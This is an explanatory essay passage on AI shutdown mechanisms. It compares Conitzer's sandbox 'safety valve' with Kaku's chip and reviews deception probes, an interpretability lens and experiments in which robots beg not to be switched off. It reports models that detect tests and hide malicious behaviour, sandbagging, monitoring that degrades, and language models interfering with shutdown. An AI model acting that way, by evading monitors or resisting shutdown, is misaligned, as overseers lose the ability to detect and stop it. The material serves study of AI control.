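Conitzer's design from March 2026 is the theoretical proposal most similar to Kaku's chip. He calls it a shutdown safety valve, after the valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. It is meant to shut an AI down when the AI becomes too capable. By then the AI may also be able to prevent the shutdown, so Conitzer makes shutting down the AI's main goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had proposed a similar tripwire in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024).

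The design has these parts:

1. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down quickly and without disturbing anything else. If it can't, its secondary goal is to help people with their work.
2. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other. A sandbox is a restricted part of a computer from which a program is not supposed to escape. The AI communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages.
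3. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one weak on purpose. Any ability that would worry them should be enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
4. A simple, reliable shutdown button lies between the two. The designers tell the AI where it is.

The AI works on its secondary goal while it is too weak to escape, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it breaks out of the inner sandbox and presses the button that shuts it down. The designers could, for example, catch an AI that gains unrestricted access to the internet by setting up a website that shuts it down on the first visit. They could catch one that is learning to manipulate people by giving it puzzles about what other people think and letting the right answers open the inner sandbox. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating a real person.

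Conitzer's AI would help to set off its own tripwire, whereas Kaku's chip would have to detect what the robot was thinking. Conitzer's design also doesn't depend on people noticing the danger in time, or being willing to switch off a machine that is making them money.

He sketches a proof that nobody using the design would ever create a dangerous AI. It rates an AI by a list of its abilities. Suppose that skill at hacking runs from 0 to 10, becomes dangerous at 8 and is enough to escape the inner sandbox at 5. The proof needs four assumptions:

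1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a lower set is enough to open the inner sandbox.
2. The developers finish testing an AI that lies between the two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI does escape at once and press the button.
4. The developers then stop making stronger AIs.

If the developers go from a model rated 4 to one rated 9, the second assumption fails and the proof no longer applies. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and presents the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make such a system foolproof.

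Conitzer also warns that an AI whose goal is to be off might choose a terrible way to achieve it, such as blowing up the world. It might first create other powerful AIs to make sure that it stays off, or delay shutting down while it rearranges the world to make its plan safer. If its goal is only to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down, then gather resources to press it again and again. Conitzer suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down", but he doesn't claim that this solves the problem.

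Soares and colleagues had warned of a related danger, that a machine wanting people to switch it off might manipulate or threaten them until they do. Goldstein and Robinson think this is not so serious. Conitzer would put a button within the AI's reach, so that a capable AI can switch itself off without anyone's help. An AI that could frighten people but couldn't escape the inner sandbox would still be dangerous, and he would take it as a sign that the inner sandbox was too strong.

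Training might also give the AI a different goal from the one its developers intended, and the difference might not show during testing. Even an AI with the right goal might reason about it in unexpected ways. For example, it could decide to help similar AIs shut down before shutting itself down, because it would want them to help it too. Conitzer admits this sounds fanciful, but says the design is for machines whose thinking people may not be able to follow.

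Other dangers come from people. A company whose AI keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the AI can do serious harm before it can reach the button. If the AI never shuts down, people may come to depend on it completely, and it may later work out how to escape. To reduce this risk, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

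Today's systems fit the design poorly. Many AI agents have free access to the internet, so the website would soon shut them down, and developers would have to leave it out. Conitzer expects that a simple version built on a current language model might spend its time looking for a way out instead of working. A model that had learned to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its other work. The proof's third assumption would then fail, even though the model had understood its instructions.

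Conitzer's software sandboxes don't address the physical danger of a robot's body. A humanoid that can lift a patient is strong enough to kill one, however stupid it is, and puzzles about other people's thoughts don't measure physical strength. His valve also responds only when a machine becomes more capable, so Kaku's faulty drone would never trigger it.

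## Experiments on detecting intentions and on switching machines off

Kaku's chip would have to detect murderous thoughts in a robot's brain. If that brain is a neural network, researchers already have a rough version of the chip. They record the network's internal activity and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise properties such as deception from it. No program can recognise every dangerous program, so a probe can only work statistically. Its usefulness depends on how many dangers it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

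Most of this research is about language models that lie rather than robots that plan violence. Lies are easier to study because a researcher can tell a model to lie and then check the answer.

### Training a probe

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. The basic experiment went like this:

1. The model answered 1,000 factual questions under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to give false answers. This produced 2,000 answers, half of them labelled as lies.
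2. At the end of each answer, Kumar recorded the activity in every layer of the network. In the largest model, the record for one layer is a list of 5,376 numbers.
3. For each layer, a standard statistical method found a weight for every number in the list, so that the weighted total was high for lies and low for honest answers.
4. Kumar tested the probes on answers that they had not seen in training, and reported the layer that worked best.

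The finished probe is a short formula:

probability of a lie = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from the model, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A chip could calculate this almost instantly.

Researchers usually rate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all four models.

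It is less clear what the probes detected. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the answers labelled as lies may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes separated these from honest answers just as well as they separated real lies, so they were recognising that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it did. Kumar points out that they could have been detecting an intention to deceive or just the effect of the instruction. The difference matters for Kaku's chip because nobody will have instructed the robot he worries about to commit murder.

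### Lies the probe was not trained on

Kumar also tested the probes on kinds of deception that were not in their training data. In one set of examples, the model played a character who had to deceive someone. In another, it contradicted a belief it appeared to hold. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

| Trained on | Tested on false facts | Tested on role play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
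|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was nearly perfect at detecting the kind of deception it was trained on and mostly useless on the others. A score of 0.15 is much worse than guessing, since it means the probe usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. The highest score on an unfamiliar kind of deception across the four models was 0.874.

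When the largest model answered like a pirate, a poet or a small child, probes with the standard training fell to the level of chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average score on four other styles rose to 0.983. Varied training can therefore make a probe much more robust, at least to changes in style. Kumar worked alone, tested one family of models, and studied only lies that the models were instructed to tell, so the result may not carry over to a model that deceives people without being instructed to.

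*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) helps to explain such failures. It tested a probe trained on one collection of lies on three new cases, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probe scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while new probes trained on examples of each case scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The model's activity therefore contained the information needed to detect the deception, but the original probe had learned a pattern that didn't carry over to the new cases.

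That is encouraging for anyone who has examples of the behaviour they want to detect. But deception alone takes many forms. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on models that claim to be human, models that conceal information about a user's gender, and models that give false answers to requests for help with a weapon. Plans to kill someone would vary at least as much, from stabbing them with a kitchen knife to giving them the wrong dose of medicine.

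Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. A false answer could be a lie, a mistake or a performance that the user asked for. Without reliable labels, researchers cannot tell whether a detector is right. The three looked at several ways round the problem and thought that none would be enough alone.

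However, a probe may not need many examples of bad behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that adding many harmless examples generally helps when researchers have only one to ten verified bad ones. Probes on larger models also needed fewer bad examples. A robot maker could collect plenty of harmless examples from ordinary working days, but it would still need a few genuine murderous plans, and accident records contain none. It could tell a robot in a simulation to plan a murder, but then the probe might learn to recognise the instruction, as Kumar's probes may have done.

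Google has tried to make probes practical for detecting Gemini users who want help with something harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes were much cheaper than having a second language model read every conversation, which could double the cost. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and training on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The same difficulty would arise with a robot that remembers its whole day.

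### Reading unspoken words

Someone has to decide what a probe should detect before training it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't require this choice. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It produces a list of words for the concepts active inside a model that the model could express, even if it never does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the thoughts a person is aware of, such as a plan to go shopping, as opposed to the brain's unnoticed work of keeping the body upright.

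The researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activity affects the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave them a table of numbers, J, for each layer. The average shows what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say, not just what it leads to in one conversation. To read a particular pattern h, they calculate

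scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model itself uses to choose its next word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into scores that add up to 1. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer, so the model was apparently keeping track of its progress.

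The safety tests are closer to what Kaku has in mind. The lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model's output did not mention them. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". If a robot's brain were a language model, a chip with such a lens might detect some plans the robot never mentioned.

The same tests revealed a difficulty in certifying such a chip. The lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had classified the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these concepts from the model's activity, previously hidden malicious behaviour could emerge. A robot may likewise behave well in an inspector's laboratory partly because it detects that it is being tested.

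Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. It also covers a small part of what the model does. Suppressing these concepts leaves a model able to speak fluently and draw many simple conclusions, though it performs poorly on more complex reasoning. A plan that takes weeks would probably involve reasoning the lens can read, but a fault that makes a drone fire at human shapes might not.

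A list of words also doesn't establish what a robot intends. "Kill" might appear while a robot nurse disinfects a table, so someone would have to decide which words, in which situations, justify cutting the power. The published examples show that the lens can help an investigator who has time to think about each reading, but deciding automatically when to stop a robot is harder.

A simpler way to detect a model's intentions is to read what it writes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second program can search this text for signs of a dangerous plan. But the text may leave out things that influenced the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A chip that relied on such text could become worse at detecting dangerous plans when the robot received new software, even if the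 chip itself hadn't changed.

### A million false alarms a day

Suppose somebody solves these problems and installs a very good detector in a million robots, each of which makes 1,000 decisions a day. If one decision in ten million is dangerous, the robots make 100 dangerous decisions a day out of a billion. The detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous decisions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the safe ones.

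It finds 99 of the 100 dangers. It also flags 0.1 per cent of nearly a billion harmless decisions, which makes about a million false alarms a day, or one for every robot. Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. At five minutes each, checking the alarms would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. If the chip instead cut the power at every alarm without a check, the average robot would shut down once a day for no reason.

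The detector raises many false alarms because harmless decisions far outnumber dangerous ones, even though it is wrong about only one harmless decision in a thousand. If one decision in a hundred were dangerous, about ten out of eleven alarms from the same detector would be correct.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a detector can catch dangerous decisions while raising very few false alarms. A detector could score 0.1 per cent of harmless decisions above every dangerous one and rank everything else correctly. Its AUROC would be 0.999, but if it were allowed to flag less than 0.1 per cent of harmless decisions, it would catch no dangerous ones. The tests are also too small to measure such low false alarm rates. Kumar's test set for false facts had about 200 honest answers, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of about 0.5 per cent, five times the rate in this example.

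*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a good score is not enough to justify an alarm. It cites earlier work on a critic, a program that judges an AI agent's steps. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on its judgements could still make the agent less successful. A robot that stops halfway through a job because of a false alarm may leave things worse than if it had never started.

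The false-alarm rate can also change after the robots go on sale. A probe raises an alarm when its score passes a fixed threshold, which the maker sets using one version of the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to a model could shift the false-alarm rate at the old threshold while the AUROC hardly changed. If an update doubled the rate, the robots in the example would raise two million false alarms a day. A maker who checked only the AUROC would probably not notice the change in advance.

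This problem, at least, has a workable solution. The maker can run a set of prompts known to be harmless through the updated model and estimate how many would now set off an alarm. In the study, this check caught most of the damaging updates. After the researchers reset the threshold using harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate was between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

### Second checks and higher thresholds

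A second, slower detector can reduce false alarms by checking everything the first one flags. If it confirms 95 per cent of the real dangers and rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms, false alarms fall from a million a day to 10,000, and dangers caught fall from 99 to 94. About 105 people could review the remaining alarms at five minutes each.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a similar arrangement on conversations with language models. Probes that needed little compute monitored every conversation and passed uncertain cases to a language model that needed more. The combination could do better than either part alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. This suggests that the two made somewhat different mistakes. A second detector doesn't help when it makes the same mistake as the first, such as classifying a robot butcher as a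 murderer.

Getting a second opinion also takes time, and the robot has to do something while it waits. If it carries on, it may hit someone before the answer arrives. If it pauses, it will still do so once a day on average, though perhaps only for a second or two. That would hardly matter in a warehouse, but it could be dangerous on a staircase. A sudden event could also set off thousands of alarms at once and overwhelm the reviewers, as the San Francisco power cut did to the people who supervised Waymo's cars.

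Alternatively, the maker can raise the threshold so that the chip reacts only to very high scores. How many dangers it then misses depends on how much the scores of dangerous and harmless decisions overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the centres of the curves must be about 5.4 standard deviations apart for the chip to catch 99 per cent of dangers while giving false alarms on 0.1 per cent of harmless decisions. The rates of missed dangers and false alarms at other thresholds can be calculated from that distance.

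| Harmless decisions flagged | False alarms a day | Dangers caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 88 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 75 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 59 |

With the highest threshold, more than a third of alarms are real, and a person could take each one seriously, but the chip misses 41 dangerous decisions a day. At 10,000 false alarms a day, raising the threshold catches 88 dangerous decisions and the second check catches 94, so the second check is better if the two detectors make different mistakes. Real scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve so far from its centre, and a few odd but harmless situations could produce very high scores. The table is therefore more likely to overstate the detector's performance than to understate it.

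A planned murder would involve several dangerous decisions, so the chip would have several chances to detect it. If the chip has a 59 per cent chance of catching each decision, and its errors are independent, it has almost a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one out of five. But a probe that wasn't trained on a particular kind of plan may miss all five for the same reason. And a sudden attack may involve only one decision.

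Before letting the chip control the power supply, a maker could run it in ordinary robots and count its false alarms. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million harmless decisions without a false alarm, a number that a million robots make in 43 minutes. This trial would not measure how many dangers the chip misses.

### When the robot asks to stay on

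Many of these remedies leave the final decision to a person. Psychologists have found that people sometimes leave a robot on when it asks them not to switch it off.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) invited 49 people to play the code-breaking game Mastermind with an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive cat's face. For eight minutes the robot suggested moves, which were clever for some players and stupid for others. It was also either polite or pushy. The experimenters had told the players that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the players were told to switch it off, the robot began to beg. As they turned the dial to switch it off, its speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

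Everybody switched it off, but some took much longer than others. The table gives the average time from the order until the dial reached "off".

| | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

After a software error and some other mishaps, the analysis included only 38 people, in groups of eight or eleven. Times varied widely within the groups, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much the begging delayed people. It does suggest that people hesitate longer before switching off a robot that has been clever and pleasant, qualities most companies want in their robots.

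Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, analysed 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with Nao and played a question game. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid. The others heard no plea.

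Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who tried to switch it off, the average delay was 10.0 seconds with the plea and 4.7 seconds without. People who left it on said, for example, that they felt sorry for it, that it did not want to be off, that they were curious, or that they had been given a free choice.

That last reason is fair, because nobody had told the participants to switch the robot off. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a third of people would disobey an order. Surprisingly, the plea caused the longest delay, 14.4 seconds on average, when the robot had behaved like a machine until then. When it had chatted and told jokes, the delay was 6.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that a sudden show of fear from such a businesslike robot confused people.

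The video recordings also show that 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, even though the experimenter had explained that they had to hold the button down. Eight of the 35 needed between four and seven attempts, and eleven people needed the experimenter's help. A large red button that works with one press avoids this safety problem.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, nearly repeated the experiment, but they told their 106 Hungarian students at the start that they must switch Nao off when they had finished. The students guided the robot across a board, exchanged directions with it, or talked to it about an imaginary journey. When they reached for the button, it said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to turn it off. Even so, 35 students (33 per cent) left it on, compared with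 30 per cent in the German experiment. The average time to a decision was 19.6 seconds.

The study had no group without a plea, so it is only a partial replication, but the effect clearly persisted despite an explicit instruction. People with a favourable attitude to robots were more likely to give in. Students who had been in charge of the robot were faster than the others to refuse its request, but slower to agree to it. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024) reports average pauses ranging from 8.8 seconds in the fastest group to 45.2 seconds in the slowest.

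Őrsi concludes that about a third of people will obey such a request in any context. That goes too far, since all three of his tasks were harmless games with the same small robot. It also conflicts with Bartneck's experiment, in which none of the 38 players refused to switch the robot off. If each had had a one in three chance of refusing, the chance of that result would be about one in five million. The iCat looked less human than Nao. Its players also got the order twice, before the game and again just before they had to act, while Őrsi's students got it only at the start. Either difference could explain why none of Bartneck's players refused.

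A robot can affect the person who switches it off without speaking. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial arm leaned over and seemed to watch. The students then pressed a button to turn it off. For half of them, all the motors lost power at once, and most of these students described the arm as if it had died. For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before the power went off, and most said it had gone to sleep. They also liked it better. A controlled halt may therefore be easier on the person pressing the button as well as on a heavy arm. The experiment did not test whether people would press the button sooner.

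None of the robots in these experiments was threatening anyone. A worker who sees a robot crushing a colleague will probably not stop to think about the robot's feelings. The experiments are more relevant to cases where the chip signals a murderous plan in a robot that looks friendly and has done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false even after the second check. A person who has learned this from experience has a sensible reason to hesitate, as well as an emotional one if the robot asks to stay on. Kaku's chip would switch the robot off automatically, even when the alarm was false.

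In all these experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot, which did nothing to stop anyone from reaching the switch. In other tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether those models were acting to keep themselves running or only trying to finish a task under unclear instructions.
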